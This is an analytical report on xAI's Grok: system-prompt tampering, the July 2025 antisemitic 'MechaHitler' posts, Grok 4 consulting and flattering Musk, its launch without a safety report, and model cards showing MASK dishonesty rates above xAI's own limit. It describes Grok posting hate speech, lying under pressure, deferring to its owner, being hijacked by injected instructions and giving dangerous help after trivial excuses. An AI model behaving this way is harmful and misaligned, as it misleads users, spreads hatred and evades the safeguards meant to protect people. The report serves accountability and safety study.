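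A more basic weakness of updating by hand is that someone who changes the live prompt without permission is unlikely to post the new version on GitHub. The public copy would still show the approved text while Grok followed different instructions, so readers would not see the kind of unauthorised edit that led xAI to publish its prompts. Automatic publication would largely fix this.

xAI's GitHub page showed in September 2026 that the company had last updated its prompts repository on November 18, 2025, although it had updated three others that September. xAI kept releasing products in the meantime. *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for a model that can run several cooperating agents, is dated April 7, and the news list alongside *Grok Voice 3.0* shows a business version of an agent called Grok Bot arriving in September. xAI very probably wrote or changed prompts for these releases. In a 2026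 entry in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems. That is a little harsh on xAI, whose old prompts are still online, but it is fair about current ones. xAI kept its promise to publish prompts imperfectly for about six months and then, on this evidence, let it lapse.

The other two remedies are harder to judge. xAI has not described the additional checks, so outsiders cannot tell whether software enforces them or whether they apply to senior staff. It also has not disclosed the monitoring team's size or response times. Platformer called the team a rare investment in trust and safety for a Musk company, "assuming xAI actually follows through". The antisemitic posts came less than two months after the promises, so any measures xAI had introduced by then did not keep harmful instructions out.

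### The prompt as a safety control

Neither incident broke the Seoul commitments, which concern severe risks, or the RMF, which did not exist yet. Grok's remarks about South Africa were embarrassing and, to many people, offensive, but they did not help anyone build a weapon. One could reasonably treat both incidents as political bias and leave them out of an account of safety.

But xAI also made Grok's instructions part of its safety case. In its August 2025 RMF, xAI said it would "train and instruct" its public models under a basic refusal policy, which it called its "most basic safeguard against malicious use". Training changes the model itself, while the instructions can be placed in the prompt, alongside the order not to deceive users. xAI kept the "train and instruct" safeguard in the 2025 and 2026 versions of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*.

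Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore remove part of a safeguard. How much protection would be lost depends on the model. Training and the input filters would remain, and xAI's later model cards give some idea of how much the prompt alone changes certain scores. But xAI applies its risk acceptance criteria to the system as deployed, including the prompt. If someone rewrites the prompt after the system passes, the result no longer describes what people are using. A company that counts the prompt as a safeguard should control edits to it as strictly as changes to the model, and rerun the relevant tests after any edit that could affect the results.

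xAI would also probably take longer to find such an edit than it took to find the one in May. Grok's replies about South Africa were public and absurd, and thousands of people could complain about them. If an employee deleted an instruction to refuse dangerous requests, Grok would still answer questions about baseball and HBO normally. The people most likely to notice would be those who wanted the dangerous answers, and they would have no reason to report it.

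## The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Seven weeks after promising new checks, xAI changed Grok again, this time deliberately. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. In June, he had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke isn't real.

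Grok's first antisemitic replies came on Saturday. It told one user that propaganda and "forced diversity" in Hollywood ruin films, and when another asked whether a particular group was behind this, it named "Jewish executives". eWeek noted that in June Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" of the media as antisemitic. The news site Gizmodo reported Saturday's replies on Sunday, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*.

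At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time that Sunday, xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompt. One, quoted in The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

### Tuesday, July 8

The worst posts came two days later. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok drew attention to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. It also identified the woman in a video screenshot as the owner of a particular X account, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found that the account appeared to be unrelated to her and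 that what seemed to be the same video had been on TikTok since 2021.

Far-right users soon noticed. Under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, someone asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people. Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and later said this was satire. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories. Sixteen members of Congress wrote in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

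xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that day and began deleting posts. By its own account it switched off @grok at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. NPR saw text replies stop that afternoon, while Grok went on producing images for a while. In the evening, a post from the Grok account said that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Musk's explanation on Wednesday was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That night xAI launched its next model, Grok 4.

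### xAI's account of the sixteen hours

xAI apologised late on Friday, July 11, for what it called "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. The statement was much more detailed than the one in May. The website *Groks instructies* has a full copy, which matches the passages that Engadget quoted.

xAI attributed the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that runs before the model and helps assemble the text it reads. According to xAI, the update unexpectedly added instructions that the company no longer meant to use. They stayed active for about 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account. xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause and that no other service using Grok was affected.

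Staff then looked for the harmful lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of a system and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They blamed three:

- One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct.
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- The third told it to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

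xAI said these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its other values and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. If a user wrote something bigoted, Grok would match the tone instead of refusing. Grok then read its own reply as part of the thread before answering the next person, so a bad exchange could get worse with every turn.

xAI called this a fault in code because, on its account, nobody had set out to change what Grok said. In May, someone had written a political instruction and got round the review process to insert it. In July, an ordinary software update brought back old text as a side effect. xAI did not accuse anyone of breaking a rule, but it also didn't say what the update was for or who had approved it.

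This distinction is reasonable, but it reflects less well on xAI than it may seem to. One disobedient employee can make an unauthorised edit. If the July account is true, Grok praised Hitler without anyone at xAI disobeying an instruction, so the company's normal release process was enough to cause the posts.

### How well the account holds up

Part of the old block nearly matches the lines on scepticism and mainstream authority in the prompt that xAI published in May, so it is plausible that an earlier version of Grok's instructions had remained somewhere in the code. But as Willison pointed out in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, the line about offending politically correct people does not appear in the published history. Outsiders therefore have only xAI's word that Grok ever received it. The line could have been in use before xAI began publishing prompts, or in code that the published files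 never covered.

The timing is a bigger difficulty. Grok's replies about Jewish executives came on Saturday, more than two days before the update that xAI blamed and a day before the new lines appeared in the published prompt, so neither change can explain them. xAI's statement was explicitly about July 8, so the Saturday replies don't contradict it, but they show it was incomplete. Something had already changed Grok's answers on this subject since June. An obvious candidate is the improvement that Musk announced on July 4, though xAI has not said what it was. Another is chance, since a language model can answer similar questions differently on different days.

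Many observers at first blamed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. In an interview on the morning of July 8, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education non-profit CivAI, attributed Grok's general rightward shift to the new prompt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Willison made the same guess about the antisemitic posts two days later. xAI deleted the line on Tuesday, which suggests that its staff suspected it too, or at least wanted to be safe. However, it is not among the three lines in the post-mortem.

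xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so nobody can check why it cleared that line. Its later conduct suggests that it believed its own finding. Grok 4's prompt still contained the permission when the model launched, and on July 15 xAI restored it for the public bot on X, according to The Decoder. A company that thought this sentence had produced "MechaHitler" would have been reckless to bring it back within a week.

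Some experts doubted that a prompt alone could explain the posts. Before xAI published its account, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*) that a change in training was more likely. He said that relying on one system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". Researchers interviewed by CNN also pointed to xAI's training, although they had no direct knowledge of its methods. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, argued that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism.

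On July 12, within a day of xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model, Musk came close to contradicting it. He wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler, and that he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduced the post.

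The two explanations are compatible if the instructions triggered the posts and the training made them possible. xAI presented the instructions as the root cause, but its account identifies only a plausible trigger. It explains fairly well why Grok became so much worse on one day and why it was so easy to goad. It doesn't explain why a few lines on tone and candour were enough to make a commercial chatbot praise Hitler. It also fits the baited replies better than the unprompted ones that Engadget reported, in which there was less hatred to mirror.

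### Whether the May remedies worked

xAI may have literally kept its May promise that employees could not modify the prompt without review, since by its account no one edited the prompt. But a check on the prompt file alone cannot catch code that adds text afterwards. xAI needed to check the finished text that reached the model. If anyone had compared that text before and after the update, they would have easily seen the extra instructions.

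xAI also described tests that should have caught the problem. Before releasing changes to @grok, it said, it follows standard procedures that include trying out the bot's prompt on the range of "personas" found on X. Any realistic set of personas would include a few extremists. xAI did not say whether the July 7 update went through these tests. If it did, they were poor, and if it didn't, a change that reached every reply on X had escaped the company's main safeguard.

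The Sunday lines were deliberate and public, so a reviewer presumably approved them. Grok had blamed Jewish executives for the content of films one day earlier, so telling it to worry less about political correctness was careless, even if the line later proved harmless.

The 24-hour monitoring team did badly in its first big public test. xAI said that it noticed bad responses on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. If "morning" means before noon, it left the bot running for more than three hours after noticing them, and perhaps much longer. A post from the Grok account that Tuesday said xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's millions of users for helping it to spot problems quickly. This suggests that users raised the alarm, as they had in February and May. Users and reporters had already noticed the Saturday replies, two days before the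 update.

Shutting the bot down was the right decision and stopped the harm at once. But sixteen hours is a long time for a service whose mistakes are all public, especially since the update went live late at night on the West Coast, when round-the-clock monitoring should be most useful.

Publishing the prompts was a more limited failure. Readers of xAI's GitHub page saw the lines added on Sunday within a day. But they could not see the block that xAI later held responsible, so many people spent the week analysing the wrong text.

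xAI then announced new remedies. It deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system that had let them in, reran the threads that had gone wrong and added further monitoring and pre-release checks. It gave no details of those checks. Nor did it mention the block on hate speech that it had announced on Tuesday, which would have been the most useful safeguard, because a filter on finished replies works whatever the cause of a bad one. The members of Congress asked on July 21 what xAI had done after May, whether the July 4 release had gone through the same process and whether tests had given any warning. They wanted answers by August 11. xAI does not appear to have published any.

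### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Within two days of Grok 4's launch, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The summary of its reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported similar searches on abortion and US immigration law. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok did not search for his views when asked about the best type of mango.

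Willison doubted the simplest explanation, that Grok had been instructed to follow Musk, because Grok readily recited its system prompt and the description of its search tool, and neither mentioned him. His best guess was that Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own because it identified xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Changing the question from "who do you support" to "who should one support" led Grok to search more widely and compare the arguments on both sides, which was evidence for this guess. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer quoted in SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025), also thought the behaviour seemed "baked into the core" of the model and did not come from its prompt.

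On July 15 xAI gave almost the same explanation as Willison. It said that when users asked Grok for its opinion, Grok reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. This account is better supported than the one for July 8, because Willison had reached it independently four days earlier from evidence that anyone could reproduce.

The other fault appeared on July 13, when Riley Goodside, a user of the $300-a-month Grok 4 Heavy, asked it to reply with only its surname and it answered "Hitler". Several other users got the same answer, according to Tech Issues Today (2025). xAI said that Grok, having no surname, had searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Its answer thus drew on jokes and news stories about the previous week's posts.

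xAI treated both faults with more instructions. One new line told Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI soon had to extend this second line with the words "even when asked". Users had found both problems. xAI announced its fixes four days after Willison reproduced the searches for Musk's views and two days after Goodside's post.

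xAI knew these were patches. In a comment in the prompt on July 13, the company wrote that consulting Musk was not the policy it wanted for a "truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". In its statement two days later, it did not say when that fix would arrive.

### Musk's corrections and Grok's flattery

Musk kept correcting Grok's answers while xAI was telling it to think independently of him. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to fix the answer by morning. It changed to "low fertility rates", one of his long-standing concerns, according to a New York Times investigation recounted by WUSF (2025). The Times also found that by July 11 xAI's updates to Grok's prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, although Grok still leaned left on abortion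 and discrimination. A version for businesses that runs without these prompts answered much more neutrally. Much of the political slant therefore came from xAI's instructions, and telling Grok to ignore Musk's stated beliefs does little to limit his influence if he can have those instructions rewritten.

In November 2025 Grok began heaping praise on Musk, telling users on X, for example, that he was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it, much as he had blamed its compliance with users in July. xAI had told Grok in July not to borrow Musk's opinions, but that instruction did not cover praise for him. The promised fix to the model evidently had not removed its tendency to favour its owner, though leading questions can also draw flattery out of a chatbot. Musk posted his explanation on November 20, two days after xAI last updated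 its public prompts, so those prompts do not show any correction xAI made to Grok's instructions in response.

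## Grok 4's launch without a safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 late on July 9, 2025, the day after it had shut down @grok for praising Hitler. It published no model card. According to Nolan, xAI had not disclosed safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either, so the omission was normal for the company. But xAI was now claiming to have the best model in the world, and other developers at that level usually reported at least some safety tests for their leading models.

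### What xAI made public on July 9

Musk and several xAI researchers introduced Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream. They had it solve an advanced maths problem, generate an image of colliding black holes and predict a World Series winner, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. They claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and Musk said that Grok 4 was "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". Users could try it immediately, or pay $300 a month for a version in which several agents work on a problem together. xAI also gave release months for a coding model, an agent and a video generator.

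The company explained much less about how it had built Grok 4. It disclosed that training had taken more than ten times as much processing power as for the previous version, and that it had taught the model to use certain tools. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* listed the training methods, the training data and most details of the architecture as undisclosed. Other developers also keep many such details secret for commercial reasons. Unlike them, xAI also did not disclose which dangerous capability evaluations it had run, how Grok 4 had scored or what safeguards it had added.

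Outsiders could fill only part of this gap. They could send test questions to Grok 4 through the API, but the safeguards would be on, so a refusal would reveal little about what the model knew. For its later report on dangerous capabilities, xAI tested the model with the safeguards removed. Outsiders can't do this because the model runs only on xAI's servers.

Willison, who doesn't work for any of the large AI developers, treated the missing card as a question of trust. He cited it as one reason xAI needed "to do a lot better" if it expected other programmers to build on Grok.

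### Complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known criticism came from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said that "mechahitler" was the smallest problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reproduced Barak's posts at length in the issue *AI #125*.

Barak complained that xAI had published no system card and no information about any safety tests. He also said it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Safety training, which is separate from testing, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Barak pointed out that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods.

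Barak's third complaint concerned the companions, animated characters that xAI added to the Grok app within days of the launch. One of them, Ani, is an anime-style character who plays the user's girlfriend. Barak said that chatbots already had serious problems with users' emotional dependence, and that this feature was an attempt to amplify the worst of them. A model card would not have answered this objection, because it was to the product itself. Neither the Seoul commitments nor xAI's draft framework dealt with emotional dependence, so xAI broke no promise by releasing the companions. They may still have been a bad idea, especially for lonely or young users.

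Barak also thought the missing report mattered even though Grok 4 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Guarding against everyday harms and disasters, he wrote, often requires "exercising the same muscles": testing models, publishing the results, researching safeguards and monitoring the system after release. A company that has never practised these on a chatbot will be badly prepared when a model is dangerous enough to need them. This seems right, and it is a better argument than any claim about what Grok 4 itself could do.

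Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that launching Grok 4 without safety documentation was "reckless" and broke with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". As Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said that they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and record their findings, and that "xAI does not".

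Anyone could confirm that xAI had published no findings, but Marks could not know whether it had assessed the model. Elsewhere in his posts he wondered "what evals they ran" and whether xAI had done them properly, which assumes it ran some. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent writer who tracks AI companies' safety practices, went further that month and asserted that xAI had done no dangerous capability evaluations. He added that xAI's safety framework was overdue and that the draft was not a real plan.

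### The reply from Dan Hendrycks

Only Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser and the head of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, answered on xAI's behalf. He posted on X that it was "false" to say xAI had run no dangerous capability evaluations. He did not name the tests or give any results.

Hendrycks had relatively little to gain from defending the company. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), he was an independent adviser to xAI with a symbolic one-dollar salary and no equity. He also knew the subject well, having co-written the papers that introduced MASK and the Virology Capabilities Test. It would have been strange for him to make up tests that xAI would later have to produce. His statement is therefore decent evidence that Stein-Perlman was wrong and that Marks had overstated his case.

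Hendrycks's statement left most of the criticism unanswered. He did not say whether xAI had run the tests before deciding to launch, how Grok 4 had performed, or whether the results had led to any new safeguards, all of which Marks wanted to know. A short list of tests and dates would have answered much of this without revealing anything to competitors.

xAI itself said nothing. When Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would appear later, the company's representatives did not respond. They were not avoiding publicity in general, because that same week xAI explained why Grok 4 had searched for Musk's opinions and published the prompt changes meant to stop it. xAI was evidently willing to discuss faults that users had already found. It did not extend the same openness to tests whose results only it had.

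### What users found when they tested the refusals

An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tested Grok 4 in the two days after its launch and concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails". The tester used plain requests, sometimes with a weak excuse such as an educational purpose, and reported that Grok gave detailed help on several subjects that other leading chatbots normally refuse, including weapons, illegal drugs and self-harm. In one exchange that Mowshowitz described, Grok's reasoning included a statement that the request was dangerous and illegal, but Grok still answered it. Mowshowitz said that xAI later added a few very basic safeguards, but that these did not stop the tester's methods.

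One person ran these experiments, using a small number of questions. They suggest that Grok 4's refusals were easy to avoid, since the tester needed no elaborate jailbreak. They do not show how often it would have refused across thousands of requests, or whether its instructions would have worked. Barak listed similar subjects but did not describe how he had tested them.

Some people defended Grok on the grounds that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. xAI had made a similar exception in its reissued February draft. The defence has some force for facts in textbooks, but it is weaker when a chatbot gathers scattered material into clear steps and answers follow-up questions. It hardly applies to suicide methods, because the danger is that a person in crisis gets encouragement and a plan when they might have got help.

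The tester and Hendrycks could both have been right, since a company can carefully test a model for dangerous capabilities and still launch it with poor refusals. If xAI did this, its position was arguably worse than if it had not tested at all, because it would have known how much dangerous knowledge the refusals needed to block.

### Google and OpenAI had also left gaps

xAI's critics worked in an industry that was not keeping its own standards very well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model, but published no card with it. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that there was still none on April 9. A card followed later that month. OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks after releasing it. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a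 system card and never published one, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Meta did publish a safety report for Llama 4, which critics found short and lacking in detail.

Judged by time alone, xAI's delay differed from Google's only in degree, since Google took a few weeks to publish its report and xAI took six. OpenAI's record on GPT-4.1 is worse than either because it published no report, and a late report is more useful than none.

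Google had also made more commitments than xAI. In July 2023 it joined other companies at the White House in pledging to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI did not join that pledge. In October 2023 Google agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct with a similar provision. A critic concerned only with broken promises should therefore have criticized Google in April more harshly than xAI in July.

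The companies differed more in how they behaved while the reports were missing. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". It did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google's statement was vague, but it was official and reporters could hold the company to it, whereas xAI offered only a post by an outside adviser.

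xAI couldn't use OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 either. OpenAI could argue that the model added little risk because it was less capable than others it had documented, though whether that justifies publishing nothing is debatable. xAI, however, had introduced Grok 4 as the most intelligent model anywhere, and had no earlier safety reports that readers could use as a rough guide.

The fair comparison is therefore between companies that sometimes failed to follow their practice of publishing safety reports and xAI, which had not yet adopted that practice. In July this was close to a difference in kind, but it became one of degree once xAI published a model card.

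### Whether it matters who the critics worked for

Barak acknowledged his conflict of interest, writing that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety because he worked for a competitor, and that "it's not about competition". His main charge, that xAI had launched its best model with no safety report, was true, and Willison and Stein-Perlman, who did not work for a rival, made it too.

An employer can still influence what a critic leaves out. Barak wrote that every other frontier lab "at the very least publishes a model card with some evaluations", and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This described general practice reasonably well, but he did not mention that his own employer, OpenAI, had released GPT-4.1 without a model card three months earlier. Marks was more even-handed because he mentioned the problems at Google and OpenAI.

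In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, had publicly supported some of the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and he did not exempt Anthropic. His willingness to criticise his own employer makes it less likely that he was simply attacking a competitor in 2025, though it does not prove what his motives were.

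The conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders could not check, such as Marks's suggestion that xAI did nothing to assess safety. These claims deserved some doubt at the time, and Hendrycks's reply was a reason to doubt them more.

### The card of August 20

xAI published a seven-page model card for Grok 4 on August 20, 42 days after the launch and on the same day as its final RMF. AI Lab Watch described it as the company's first. xAI did not explain the delay in the card. It may have wanted to finish the framework first, since it presented its tests as following the RMF, but nothing in that plan would have prevented it from publishing preliminary results in July.

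xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) answers several of the questions raised in July. It refers to safety training, which Barak had been unable to confirm, and describes a refusal policy in the system prompt and filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. It also gives results for a range of dangerous capability evaluations, which fits Hendrycks's statement.

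xAI wrote that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and were easy to hijack with injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. xAI gave no figures for these faults and did not say which versions had them or when it had found out. It had released those versions to the public without reporting any safety tests, so users had no official warning at the time.

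That admission does not settle whether the July tester was right about Grok 4, which xAI presented as an improvement on its predecessors. xAI's finding that adding the refusal policy to the system prompt enabled Grok 4 to refuse "far more harmful requests" is more relevant, because it implies that the model answered many more of them without the policy. xAI did not say when it added the policy. If it did so after July 11, the policy's absence would easily explain the tester's results.

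xAI's August tests showed almost no harmful answers, but they do not disprove the earlier findings. The company built its refusal test from requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime. A request with an educational excuse might not have counted as one. And xAI reported results for the versions "now available to our customers", so the figures describe Grok 4 as it was in August, after six weeks in which the company could have changed its prompt and filters.

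The card also disclosed safety information that the public had lacked at launch. xAI named Grok 4's expert-level biology as its area of highest concern, and wrote that the model's abilities there significantly exceeded those of human experts. The company considered this serious enough to put special filters on every product that used the model. If xAI already knew this on July 9, it should have told the public that day; otherwise, it had launched the model without knowing about what it now considered the greatest concern.

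xAI did not mention the companions in the card. It did test for sycophancy, but only for whether Grok would change a factual answer to match a user's mistaken suggestion, which has little to do with emotional dependence. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of Grok, whose features by then included companions, as "Unacceptable".

In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman called the card "disappointing", but he thought the new framework's weaknesses mattered much more because the card was mostly relevant to a fraction of the risks from misuse. Musk still showed little enthusiasm for such reports. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he replied, "Why would it be a card?" when a lawyer asked him in court in April 2026 about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card.

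### What late publication could repair

Nolan wrote that the Seoul commitments included a promise to disclose a model's capabilities and inappropriate uses. The promise has no deadline, so xAI could argue that it complied on August 20. That argument fits poorly with the promise's purpose, since people need to know a model's limitations when they start using it, but it is hard to refute from the text.

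The general promise of transparency in paragraph VII also lacks a deadline. Its exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive information would do little to justify withholding the test results in July, because xAI published them six weeks later with no apparent harm and never claimed that secrecy had been necessary.

Signatories also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models' risks. xAI did little of this even in August. Its card mentioned "third-party testing" of Grok 4's hacking abilities but did not name the testers or describe their work.

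Paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, is harder to satisfy after launch, because the results are meant to affect the decision to launch. A report on the August system cannot show that they did. Hendrycks's post suggests that xAI did some of this work in time, so the evidence establishes neither a breach nor compliance. xAI could have largely settled the matter by printing the date of each test beside its score.

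## Grok's model cards measured against xAI's own thresholds

On August 20, 2025, xAI published its finalized framework and its first model card, which let outsiders check the company's results against its own limits. Under the framework, a deployed system's rate of lying on MASK questions had to be below 50%, and its rate of answering restricted biology and chemistry queries had to be below 5%. xAI repeated both limits word for word in its December 2025 framework but left them out of the June 2026 version. Between August 2025 and June 2026, it issued model cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

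By xAI's own figures, two of these five releases exceeded the limit on lying: Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, and Grok 4 Fast in its non-reasoning mode. Grok 4.1 was within the limit by 0.01. xAI didn't publish the rate at which any of the five answered restricted queries, but it published enough about Grok 4.1 to calculate an upper bound.

| Release and mode | MASK dishonesty rate (limit: below 0.50) | Restricted-query answer rate (limit: below 0.05) | Sycophancy | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | Virology test |
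|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API | 0.43 | not reported | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4, consumer apps | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.71 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0.72 | not reported | not reported | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0.47 | not reported | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 0.63 | not reported | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 | not reported |
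| Grok 4.1, thinking | 0.49 | not reported (filter misses only) | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | 0.46 | not reported (filter misses only) | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.01 | not reported |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0.27 (modified test) | not reported | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | not reported | not reported | 0.03 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

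All figures are shares between 0 and 1, and lower is safer. This includes the virology test, where a higher score means the model has more knowledge that its safeguards must restrict. Only the two columns with limits are relevant to whether xAI kept its commitments.

### How MASK produces its score

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed MASK (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025) because older tests of "truthfulness" mostly rewarded models for knowing more facts. AI Lab Watch quoted a zoo example from the dataset that shows how the benchmark's steps fit together.

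1. The testers choose a statement that is clearly true or false, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.
2. They give the model a role and a motive to lie. Here it is a marketing assistant whose job is to sell the zoo to tourists, and a tourist asks about mammoths.
3. In separate conversations they ask the same thing neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no statements they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
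4. A second language model reads all the replies and decides which version of the statement each one commits to. A hedge such as "some people say" counts as committing to neither.
5. A program compares the results. If the answer under pressure contradicts a consistent belief, it records a lie.

The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions. Refusals, evasions and cases where the model has no consistent belief count as questions but not as lies, so a model that evaded every question would score zero. A model with a rate of 0.49 may therefore have told the truth on less than 51 percent of the questions. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63 percent of the questions and, according to AI Lab Watch, answered only 14 percent honestly.

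*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. Some questions test well-known facts, as with the mammoths. In a second kind, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. In a third, the model must decide whether to stand by an earlier falsehood. The other three ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or write disinformation on request. In much of the test, then, the model can "lie" by writing what its user asked for, which would deceive whoever read the result.

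### Two releases above the limit

The clearest breach came six days after the limit took effect. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, when the limit required a rate below 50 percent. xAI tested the final release version, so it can't have fixed the problem between testing and launch.

xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention that it was above the limit. It suggested that safety training was partly to blame, because this had taught the model to answer everything except requests that clearly showed criminal intent. That is plausible given how MASK works. A request to write a misleading press statement isn't usually a crime, so a model trained this way would write it, and the test would record a lie.

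xAI also wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", since it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. There is something in this, as a programmer is unlikely to ask a coding tool about woolly mammoths. But the limit has no exemption for specialised models, and elsewhere in the same card xAI noted that people could use this one as a general-purpose chat model. The argument is also odd for a limit meant to address loss of control. Coding agents edit files and run commands, often with little supervision, so whether they report truthfully on what they did matters more than it does for most chatbots.

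xAI could have pointed to the clause in its framework that allows benefits to outweigh a bad benchmark result. It did not, and its explanation was about low risk rather than large benefits. Releasing the model was a breach of the criterion as xAI had written it, and it is hard to see another reading.

Less than four weeks later, xAI exceeded the limit again. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers a cheaper, faster version of Grok 4 that can skip its reasoning steps. The model scored 0.47 with reasoning, which is within the limit, but 0.63 without it. The criterion concerns deployed systems, and customers could use both modes, so one acceptable mode is not enough for the model to pass. Even a simple average of the two scores, 0.55, exceeds the limit.

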